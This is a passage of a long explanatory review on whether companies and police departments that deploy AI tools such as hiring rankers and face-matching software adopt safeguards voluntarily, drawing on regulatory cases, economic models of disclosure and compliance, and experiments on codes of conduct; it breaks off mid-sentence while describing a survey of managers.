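# Do companies and police departments that use AI adopt responsible practices without being legally required to?

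## What it means for an organisation to use AI responsibly, and how that can be measured

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they did not build. Employers use them to sort job applications, shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and police forces to identify people in photographs. These systems can make mistakes, and can make them more often for some groups of people than for others. Users may also stop checking the results. To guard against these problems, organisations can test the system, train the staff who use it, inform the people it affects, keep records and allow outside scrutiny. In much of the world, no AI-specific law requires any of these steps. Researchers can study whether organisations take them anyway, and what changes when someone with legal power insists, but the answers depend a good deal on what counts as taking them.

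### Deployers and vendors

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A provider, commonly called a vendor, develops an AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that builds a tool for its own recruiters is both a provider and a deployer.

An employer that rents a tool to rank job applicants did not write the software and probably cannot see inside it, but it does choose which jobs to use the tool for, where to set the cut-off, and whether anyone reads the applications that fall below. As an indication of scale, *Key findings* on automated recruitment (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles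 and puts every eligible applicant through a personality assessment.

In another example, a detective uploads a still from a security camera to a face-matching program. The program compares it with a database of photographs and returns a list of people who look similar, and the detective picks one. The police department is the deployer and the company selling the program is the vendor. The list is an investigative lead, meaning information that may point to a suspect but does not by itself justify an arrest.

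An organisation can use a good AI product badly. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that face-matching software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but that nobody has independently tested it the way police use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* (2025), argued that she was blaming the wrong party, because the police rather than the software were usually at fault in the known failures. On either view, a vendor's laboratory score is little help in judging whether a detective should act on a particular match.

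### The safeguards

For the purpose of assessing the evidence, a responsible practice is a concrete safeguard, not an attitude. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, which applies to organisations that deploy AI, covers most of the usual safeguards but does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

| Safeguard | The employer | The detective's department | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for errors and bias | Compares how often the tool selects people from different demographic groups (a bias audit) | Measures wrong matches on the kind of images it really uses | A tool that fails often, or fails one group more, without anyone knowing |
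| Control of inputs | Checks that the data suit the job in question | Refuses to search with very poor photographs | Bad results from bad material |
| Training | Teaches recruiters what a score does and does not measure | Teaches detectives that a match is only a lead | Automation bias, the habit of trusting software blindly |
| Human review | Gives a recruiter the time and authority to overrule the ranking | Requires corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the match | Software deciding alone |
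| Notice | Tells applicants about the tool | Discloses the search to the defendant | People having no chance to contest a mistake |
| Records and monitoring | Keeps scores and the recruiters' decisions | Logs each search and what followed from it | Errors that nobody can trace or count |
| Outside audit | Lets an independent examiner test the tool and its use | Opens its search logs to an inspector | The deployer marking its own work |

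Human review is the hardest of these to define. The ICO separates tools that make decisions from those that only support a human decision-maker, and many employers believe, often wrongly, that theirs only provides support. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), summarising the regulator's position, notes that a decision is automated if the person reviewing it cannot genuinely influence the outcome. Employers can easily end up making automated decisions because they use these tools to save time, and reading 10,000 applications at three minutes each would take 500 hours. The ICO saw this tension between human review and saving time most clearly where employers were rejecting people.

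A detective who checks a match by showing it to a witness learns very little, because the witness is responding to the same resemblance as the software did. A search through a large database is very good at finding people who resemble the suspect. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, told the Post that a victim who then sees such a person's picture is highly likely to pick it, even if the person is innocent. A phone record or a fingerprint would be better corroboration because it doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

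### Accountability

A deployer could do nearly everything in the table and still not be accountable to anyone. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also applies well to organisations that use AI.

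The consequences need not be a fine. Bovens argues that an ombudsman with no power to punish can still qualify, because exposure does damage and a parliament may act on the ombudsman's findings. The actor doesn't have to be sanctioned in any given case, but a sanction must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

A written policy does not meet this definition. If a police manual includes a facial recognition policy, a sergeant may discipline a detective who ignores it, and Bovens would count the sergeant as a forum for the detective. But the department has not explained itself to anyone outside who can judge it. Publishing the policy online lets outsiders read it but does not give them a way to question the department. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, came to the same view about AI. Its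 *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) states, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." The report describes accountability as a chain in which information makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation leads to consequences through liability, regulation or the market.

Accountability can still be voluntary. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, and he gives voluntary audits as his example. An employer that hires an independent auditor, answers the auditor's questions and publishes the verdict has made itself accountable to some degree. How accountable it is depends on whether it could have stopped the audit partway through, chosen a more lenient auditor or kept the result private.

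### Four levels of evidence

Studies of organisations that use AI measure different things, and people often cite a finding about one as if it were about another. Readers can tell what a study measures by asking four questions.

1. Does a policy exist? Anyone with the documents can settle this by reading them.
2. Do staff follow it? Answering takes logs, training records, case files or direct observation.
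3. Can an outsider check? A regulator, a court, a journalist or the person affected needs enough information to tell whether staff applied the safeguard.
4. Does a breach have consequences? Somebody has to be able to impose a cost.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, required employees to report errors by its facial recognition system but took no action to ensure that they did, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. From 2012 to 2020, the FTC alleged, the company used the technology in hundreds of stores to compare shoppers with a database of people it suspected of past wrongdoing. Employees acted on the alerts by following customers, searching them or calling the police. The reporting requirement came with a later version of the system, which let employees report a "bad match". Without such reports, nobody can know how often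 the system errs. Customers could not check either, because the company did not tell them about the technology and discouraged employees from mentioning it. The FTC describes no penalty for any of this during the eight years of use. In December 2023, it announced a settlement that bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

The complaint is also relevant to how responsibility is divided between deployer and vendor. Rite Aid bought its technology from two vendors, and the FTC alleges that the company never asked either one how much accuracy testing it had done.

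Researchers have found the same gap between rules and practice beyond this one retailer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. A handful of those studies looked at fields such as finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination law already applies. Organisations there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Counting policies can also miss responsible practice where no policy exists, as when a careful detective looks for independent evidence although her department doesn't have a policy.

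### From voluntary to compulsory

Safeguards range from voluntary self-governance to legal mandates, with many arrangements in between. Voluntary self-governance means safeguards that a deployer sets for itself and that no outside body can enforce. A legal mandate is a duty under a statute, regulation or court order, and someone has the power to enforce it.

Internal principles are the most voluntary commitment, since the company that wrote them can drop them at any time. A public pledge is harder to abandon because others have heard it. US healthcare companies made one about AI to the Biden administration in December 2023. Government guidance is also voluntary. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries, takes companies that develop or use AI through six steps, from writing responsible conduct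 into their policies to providing a remedy when something goes wrong. Purchasing conditions are stronger because they are contractual. A city can refuse to buy a face-matching program unless the vendor submits to testing, and a large client can demand a bias audit from its recruitment agency. However, these conditions bind only those who want the business, and the buyer has to care enough to enforce them.

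Statutes bind everyone within their scope, but only once they are in force and until legislators change them. Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 26* start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A court order binds a single party, often in great detail. The order that the FTC proposed for Rite Aid requires the company to notify customers, answer their complaints in writing and have its chief executive certify compliance every year. Police in Detroit accepted some of the strictest facial recognition rules in the United States when they settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* (2024). Organisations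 do not always comply, even when they are legally required to. The FTC says that Rite Aid was already breaking a 2010 order on data security, partly by conducting many of its checks on contractors orally and keeping no backup documents.

The steps of this range also overlap. BBB National Programs, in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), points out that regulators and courts refer to voluntary standards when they ask what conduct was reasonable, and that the FTC can pursue a company for deceptive claims about its AI. A pledge may therefore have legal force that the company never intended. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation in the United States, so it has an interest in concluding that independent bodies should hold companies to agreed standards without waiting for legislation. Its distinction between review and accountability is still useful.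 A company that lets somebody review its system has exchanged information, but it becomes accountable only when there are standards and an independent party to judge it against them.

In this field, "no legal requirement" means no duty specific to AI, because general law still covers AI users all along this range. An employer that unlawfully discriminates is liable even if software made the decision, and in 2023 four US agencies, including the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, jointly pledged to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems. Since February 2026, UK data protection law has allowed automated decisions more widely, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge them. Careless use of a tool can amount to negligence. American police need probable cause for an arrest, whatever produced the lead. Courts disagree over whether the Brady rule,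 which requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that could help the accused, obliges them to tell the defence about a face match. The FTC pursued Rite Aid under consumer protection law and an earlier FTC order, without an AI statute.

### Who answers the questions

Surveys can overstate how many organisations use AI responsibly if those that do are more likely to reply. Suppose a researcher writes to 1,000 companies to ask whether they test their hiring tools for bias, and 200 of them do. Companies that test have something to report and perhaps an employee whose job includes replying, so the others have less reason to reply. If half of the companies that test reply, and a tenth of those that don't, the researcher gets 100 answers of yes and 80 of no, and reports that 56% of companies test when the true figure is 20%. Statisticians call this selection bias. Almost all evidence on voluntary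 conduct has some of it, because organisations that can choose whether to adopt a safeguard can usually also choose whether to answer questions about it.

The way a sample is skewed can make a finding stronger. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on a little over 30 employers who came forward voluntarily, and the ICO says it was not an audit. Only a few of them regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias. Employers willing to talk to a regulator seem likely to be better than average, and if they are, the rest are probably doing less.

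For police departments, we can at least calculate how much missing records could change the result. The Washington Post identified 75 American departments that use facial recognition. Of these, 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of the 40 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for corroboration. In 15 of the 23, or 65%, officers had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Across all 75, the share could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 52 departments made such arrests, to 89%, if all of them did. The 75 are also not a random sample of American police departments.

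Evidence from reporters and regulators has the opposite bias, because they look for failures. The Rite Aid case is well documented because the FTC thought it was a bad one. Cases like this show that failures happen and how, but they are almost no help in estimating how often.

People who are asked about a practice may describe the rule instead, or may not know what the practice is, and even a perfect sample would not fix this. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The employers who told the ICO that a human made the decisions presumably believed it. Inspectors who can examine the records can get a more accurate picture. In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined how seven agencies used commercial and nonprofit face-search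 services. GAO found that Customs and Border Protection did not know how much its own staff used them. FBI officials had told the bureau's internal ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff had to take training before using one such service, but the FBI only recommended it. Of the 196 employees who had accessed the service, 10 had completed facial recognition training.

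## Theory: when a deployer gains from restraint and when it does not

A bias audit costs an employer money, and checking phone records before an arrest takes a detective time. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as the applicant whom a faulty tool would have rejected or the man whom the police would have arrested by mistake. A deployer that considers only its own interests will therefore take too few precautions, unless something gives it a reason to prevent errors that hurt others. Even without an AI-specific law, that reason might come from reputation, lawsuits, demands from customers and insurers, professional norms, or the wish to keep regulators away.

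### Reasons to act without a law

Reputation can restrain a deployer if people can find out how it uses AI and can then harm it, usually by going elsewhere. Shoppers can go elsewhere, but Rite Aid's customers did not know that it used facial recognition. Job applicants have less power, since an employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places loses little if a few people don't apply. Police forces have no competitors, so residents who dislike how their local force uses face matching have to work through elections or the press.

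Bad publicity may deter companies more than its financial cost would suggest, though only from conduct that becomes public. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes interviews at large corporations that had been through public scandals. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives still regarded their good name as priceless.

A lawsuit requires a victim who knows that AI was involved and can prove that it caused harm. The threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour only if the people who could have prevented the harm bear the cost. A private firm does bear it, but the applicants it rejects rarely learn why. Someone who is arrested may never learn that a face match led to the arrest. If he sues and wins a settlement, taxpayers usually pay for it. The police department loses money only if the city takes the sum out of the police budget, although a settlement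 can also impose new rules, as Detroit's did.

Customers can demand safeguards if they bear some of the risk and can check what they are getting. For example, a recruitment agency's large corporate clients have a reason to ask for a bias audit if they face discrimination claims. A police force has no customers of this kind. Insurers can also demand safeguards if they can tell careful deployers from careless ones. Large cities often self-insure, in which case no insurer makes demands of their police. A small town that buys insurance is more like a private firm, because its insurer can make such demands.

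Professional norms can restrain a deployer only if the profession has a view on the practice and its members can act on that view when their employer would prefer otherwise. Ayres and Braithwaite take such motives seriously. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, profit-making nursing homes often agreed to costly changes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and managers said they did so because it was the law or was best for the residents. Recruiters and detectives have professional standards too, but standards for using AI are new, and a detective's colleagues may admire a quick arrest more than a cautious one.

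The desire to forestall regulation motivates restraint only if the threat of regulation is believable. There is also a free-rider problem, because one company's good conduct protects the whole industry while that company alone bears the burden. An industry association can help. Braithwaite (1990) observes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that firms often follow an association's advice to cooperate because they fear a political backlash against all of them. A police chief may also want to head off a ban by the city council. However, the United States has thousands of police departments, and restraint in one will do little to reassure a state legislature about the rest.

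Nearly all of these reasons depend on outsiders knowing what the deployer does. According to a well-known argument, careful deployers have a reason to publish their results. If that is right, the public could learn a great deal without a disclosure law.

### The unraveling argument

Suppose five employers have tested their hiring tools for bias and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. None has published its score, so applicants assume that each is average, a 3. The employers that scored 4 and 5 publish to correct that assumption. Applicants now know that the remaining three average 2, so the employer with a 3 publishes. The last two average 1.5, so the employer with a 2 publishes. Only the employer with a 1 hasn't published, and applicants can work out its score. Economists call this process unraveling.

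Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that voluntary disclosure doesn't require competition. In his example, a single seller of boxes of apples may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to tell the whole truth. By the same reasoning, a police force's lack of competitors does not by itself rule out voluntary disclosure. But a suspect cannot refuse to be included in a face search the way Grossman's buyer can refuse to buy.

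In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing it. Milgrom stated that for this to hold, the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the model has an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Many corporate web pages about responsible AI are similarly selective.

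The review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the basic result. Most of them fail when the public cannot see the AI.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI use that the public cannot see? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one well-defined dimension | No. Accuracy, bias and the quality of human review can move in different directions |
| Sellers know their own quality | Often not. Many deployers have never tested their tools |
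| Disclosure costs nothing | No. Testing costs money, and bad results can help someone suing the deployer |
| Sellers do not react strategically to one another | Sometimes. It is more plausible for police forces than for rival employers |
| Consumers will pay for any improvement | No. Applicants and suspects pay nothing, and the paying customer may prefer a faster tool |
| Consumers are alike | No. People whom a tool tends to misidentify have much more at stake |
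| Consumers draw rational conclusions from silence | No, if they do not know that there is anything to be silent about |
| The public knows the range of quality on offer | No. Few deployers publish error rates from real use |

The problem in the seventh row is the most serious. Grossman's buyer can see the box, but an applicant who does not know that software ranked her application has no reason to wonder why the employer published no audit. Some deployers also never test their tools, so one with terrible results can stay silent and pass for one that never ran a test.

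People are also less suspicious than the theory requires, even when they know that someone is withholding information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not sceptical enough when the informed player stayed silent, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Rejected applicants get almost no such feedback, so the laboratory result probably understates how little they suspect.

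The failure of unraveling is an argument for mandatory disclosure, but Dranove and Jin also report theoretical work in which mandates do harm. If testing is expensive and the law requires firms to disclose whatever they find, some firms will test less. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. When a product has several qualities and the law covers only one, firms may improve that one and neglect the others. A law that requires firms to publish bias results therefore also needs to require testing, and even then it might draw effort away from other checks, such as whether a hiring tool picks good employees.

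### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest theory of legal compliance treats the deployer as a calculator. It complies if

p × F > C

where p is the chance that a regulator catches and penalises it, F is the penalty and C is the cost of complying. New York City's Local Law 144 provides a real penalty to put into the formula. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent bias audit every year and publish the results, and violations cost between $500 and $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law, puts the theoretical maximum for a year at $547,500, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days.

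Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $20,000. An employer that cares only about money should then comply if it thinks its chance of paying the $547,500 maximum is higher than about 3.7% ($20,000 divided by $547,500). Publishing the audit may also help someone sue, and *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had promised liability protection to employers that publish. If publication adds $50,000 in expected litigation costs, for example through a 5% chance of losing $1 million, the total cost of complying is $70,000 and the threshold rises to about 12.8%.

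The actual penalty might also be lower than the maximum assumed here. The city might apply the lower daily rate or count only a month of violations.

| Penalty | Detection chance needed for a $20,000 audit | With $50,000 of expected litigation added |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 a day for a year ($547,500) | 3.7% | 12.8% |
| $500 a day for a year ($182,500) | 11.0% | 38.4% |
| $1,500 a day for 30 days ($45,000) | 44.4% | Over 100%, so complying never pays |

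The litigation cost varies by employer. An employer whose tool selects all groups at similar rates risks little by publishing and faces roughly the 3.7% threshold. An employer with good reason to expect large disparities faces a much higher threshold. The penalty is therefore least effective against the employers whose tools most need an audit, and published audits will tend to be favorable. *Null Compliance* describes the resulting temptation as deliberate ignorance, since an employer that never runs the audit creates no evidence that could be used against it.

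All this assumes that the city can discover violations. Its enforcement relies on complaints, and an applicant who cannot tell whether the law covers a tool will find it hard to make one. The formula also leaves out the benefits of complying, such as a better reputation or the satisfaction of obeying the law. If those are worth more than $70,000 to an employer, it will publish an audit voluntarily, even without a penalty. The formula also needs adjusting for a police force, because taxpayers pay the fine and it may hardly matter to the people deciding whether to comply.

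### Proxy compliance

A deployer or vendor that appears to comply may have done little to prevent harm. Proxy compliance means producing the visible signs of a safeguard without the safeguard itself. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how it can arise between a vendor and a deployer when both behave rationally.

The vendor moves first and chooses the system's auditability, meaning how easily others can inspect it, and the level of mitigation, meaning work that makes harm less likely. The deployer sees both choices and adopts the system if auditability reaches a fixed minimum, such as a procurement standard. It then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm follows, a regulator can penalise the vendor when there is usable evidence, which both auditability and monitoring make more likely. Independent audit rights add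 to the vendor's exposure to penalties regardless of the levels of auditability and monitoring.

In equilibrium, the vendor provides only the minimum auditability, because more would cost money and make penalties more likely. How much it mitigates depends on how much enforcement it expects. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when auditability is at the minimum and mitigation is below the socially optimal level. This definition is broad enough to include a vendor that does most of the optimal mitigation.

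A deployer has reason to monitor its vendor because evidence of a fault gives it a claim to compensation or a reason to leave. A deployer that has built its work around one vendor can't credibly threaten to leave, so it monitors less, and the vendor responds by mitigating less. Burnat and Davidson prove that if there are no independent audit rights and enforcement is weak enough to begin with, high enough switching costs always produce proxy compliance.

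In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to reduce it to zero. When switching vendors is hard and there are no independent audits, the vendor's efforts lower the chance to 37%. Making switching much easier lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. The vendor meets the same visible standard in all three cases, so a buyer who looked only at the documentation could not tell them apart.

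These numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson did not fit them to data. The model has one vendor and a single round, so the vendor cannot build a reputation. Its audit result also assumes that the auditor has real access and that someone will act on the findings. Burnat and Davidson warn that an outside audit can become another form of proxy compliance.

The most useful result for deployers is that they monitor more when they are more exposed to harm themselves. If wrongful arrests do very little harm to a police department, the model predicts that the department will not monitor its face-matching software closely, even if it could change vendors immediately.

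### When weak rules make things worse

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a binding safety standard is not always better than none. Their model has a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In its simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters. The developer raises safety from zero, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each pays a cost that grows with the square of its own contribution. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and the two divide that revenue in shares they agreed on beforehand. If either walks away, both get nothing. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for one or both, with penalties strict enough that nobody breaks it.

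They prove that, whenever both parties get some of the revenue, some minimum safety standard for the specialist alone would make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. Such a standard is always below the level of safety the two would have reached without it.

For example, suppose the cost and revenue constants are 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer contributes 0.25 to safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5 and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the existing level. The developer can then contribute nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in business. Without the rule,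 the specialist would have added only 0.25, so the developer would have earned less by contributing nothing than by contributing 0.25.

A drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but the same formulas can give larger drops. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that standard, so a requirement of 0.4 would reduce safety by a fifth. Standards above 0.5 cannot lower safety in this way.

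Laufer and colleagues also prove that, whenever both parties receive a share of the revenue, suitable standards set slightly above each party's unregulated level make the product safer and increase both parties' profits. In the example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1 doubles the product's safety and raises each party's profit to 0.25. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

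This result is too narrow to be a general case against regulating deployers. The specialist in the model is more like a company that turns a language model into a hiring tool than an employer that rents the finished product. A weak rule also backfires only if the developer would have invested in safety voluntarily, as it does in the model because safer products earn more. Where buyers can't see safety or don't care about it, developers may make little voluntary effort for a weak rule to displace. New York's law puts its duties on employers, although most of the tools come from vendors. The theorem still does not apply to it directly, because the law requires an audit but sets no minimum level of fairness.

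### The case for self-regulation

The best theoretical case for self-regulation drops the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that deployers care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the same business can be greedy on some occasions and responsible on others, and that a regulator has to deal with both. Greedy firms will exploit a regulator that relies entirely on persuasion, but one that begins with punishment insults firms that were trying to do the right thing, and they may resist. Punishment is also expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes everyone will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Detailed rules go out of date quickly in industries where technology changes fast, which is a point in favour of self-regulation for AI in particular.

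Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, responsive regulation, is to start with cooperation and get tougher only if it fails. The regulator penalises a firm that cheats and forgives it if it reforms, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. The political scientist John Scholz had already recommended this strategy on the assumption that firms only want to minimise their costs. Ayres and Braithwaite hold a very different view of human motives, and they regard the agreement as a strong point in the strategy's favour.

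Braithwaite illustrates the approach with a pyramid of sanctions. Most regulatory activity is at the bottom, where the regulator tries to persuade. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. A second pyramid applies to whole industries and starts with self-regulation. Next is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government approves them and enforces them if the firm does not. Above that are ordinary government rules with increasingly automatic punishment.

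The theory therefore supports self-regulation only while the regulator can withdraw it. Braithwaite says that removing the top of the pyramids makes both self-regulation and persuasion less likely to work. Having only a drastic sanction, such as taking a television station off the air, is almost as bad, he says, because firms know that the regulator will hardly ever dare to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. This was one official's impression and not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, most voluntary compliance depends on a credible threat to a small minority of firms.

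The evidence for the theory was thin at first. Braithwaite took part in a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which identified a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. He found this suggestive, but acknowledged that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. Later experience was mixed, and Mascini (2013) notes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out.

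Using it on AI deployers would raise two further difficulties. Tit-for-tat requires a regulator that can see when a firm has stopped cooperating, which is hard when the use of AI is hidden. Most of the penalties at the upper levels of the pyramid also can't be applied to police forces, since no regulator is going to close a city's police department over its face searches. A regulator could forbid the department to use a particular tool, much as the FTC did with Rite Aid, but only if a legislature or a court had given it that power.

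## Experiments: codes, discretion, auditors and the prospect of regulation

Theory suggests that a deployer's promises will do little unless someone outside can check them and penalize the deployer for breaking them. An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning outside auditors to some employers but not others, then comparing what happens to their applicants. Researchers have rarely run such experiments, and only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed ran controlled experiments. One likely reason is that employers have little to gain from letting a researcher decide at random whether they test their hiring tools.

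Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from people and companies that were not using AI, including software developers, chemical companies, police officers with body cameras and factory owners in India. How far it applies to AI users depends on how similar the two groups' incentives are, which varies from study to study.

### A code of ethics

The cheapest safeguard is a written code. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that was then updating it for the first time since 1992. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers were asked to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the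 company's culture. The rest were told that the ACM code was the backbone, and were shown a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, mostly adapted from posts on a programmers' forum, and for each one picked one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept emissions within the limits only when it detected an official test. Of the professionals who received the code, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who did not receive it.

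This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. With so few professionals, the experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed the answers to a dilemma by at least roughly 27 percentage points. The control group had also just read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. And people were reporting what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices in hypothetical situations, and others that found no effect.

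The Volkswagen scandal may have influenced the students more than the code did. Nineteen of them mentioned it afterwards, and none of the 19 had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

The developers in this experiment are more like a vendor's staff than a deployer's. Still, an AI policy that a recruiter reads once during her first week and never hears about again resembles the code in the experiment, and probably wouldn't have a much larger effect. The experiment did not test a policy that a supervisor enforces.

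### An industry code without penalties

Companies can also adopt a code together and press one another to follow it. The US chemical industry tried this in October 1989 with its Responsible Care programme. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that they have emerged only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

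*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined how well the Chemical Manufacturers Association's programme worked by comparing participating companies with non-participants. It is not a true experiment, because companies chose whether to take part. Each of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes but did not specify what the programmes should achieve. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone.

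Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Many economists expected it to fail, because polluters could join to disguise their poor performance, and members could adopt the codes on paper without putting them into practice. Other scholars thought informal pressure might be enough, because chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, new norms would spread, and companies would learn from one another at the association's many workshops.

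The results supported the economists' view. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the social pressure even in a powerful self-regulatory scheme, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. However, companies with bad records may have had more reason to want the respectability of membership, so a difference between members and non-members could partly reflect who joined.

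According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at members, without comparing them to non-members, might have credited Responsible Care with this improvement. The same mistake is easy to make with companies that sign an AI pledge and then report that they have improved.

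Responsible Care later became stricter. In the same article, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. This generalisation about many programmes does not isolate the effect of adding a sanction or an outside check to any one of them, but it agrees with Ayres and Braithwaite's view that self-regulation works only under threat.

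The American nuclear power industry operates under such a threat. According to King and Lenox, its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a member. The regulator then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

A voluntary AI code would have the same weaknesses as the original Responsible Care if it prescribed processes instead of results and let companies assess themselves. It would probably be even easier to evade, because outsiders can measure a chemical plant's emissions but not how many good applicants a hiring tool rejects. King and Lenox also note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a shared code, which would hinder employers much more than police departments.

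### Telling managers about regulation

If companies restrain themselves to keep regulators away, hearing about possible regulation should change what they plan to do. Lee, Larsen and colleagues tested this in an online survey of American managers (*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, 2019). They excluded non-managers, people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees and those who were not paying attention, which left 1,245 managers in healthcare, retail and transport.

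Every manager read a short passage about the growing use of AI. For the control group, it went on to mention bias, safety, privacy and the need to explain what algorithms do, but it left out the law. The other managers read about one of four legal developments, which the researchers assigned at random:

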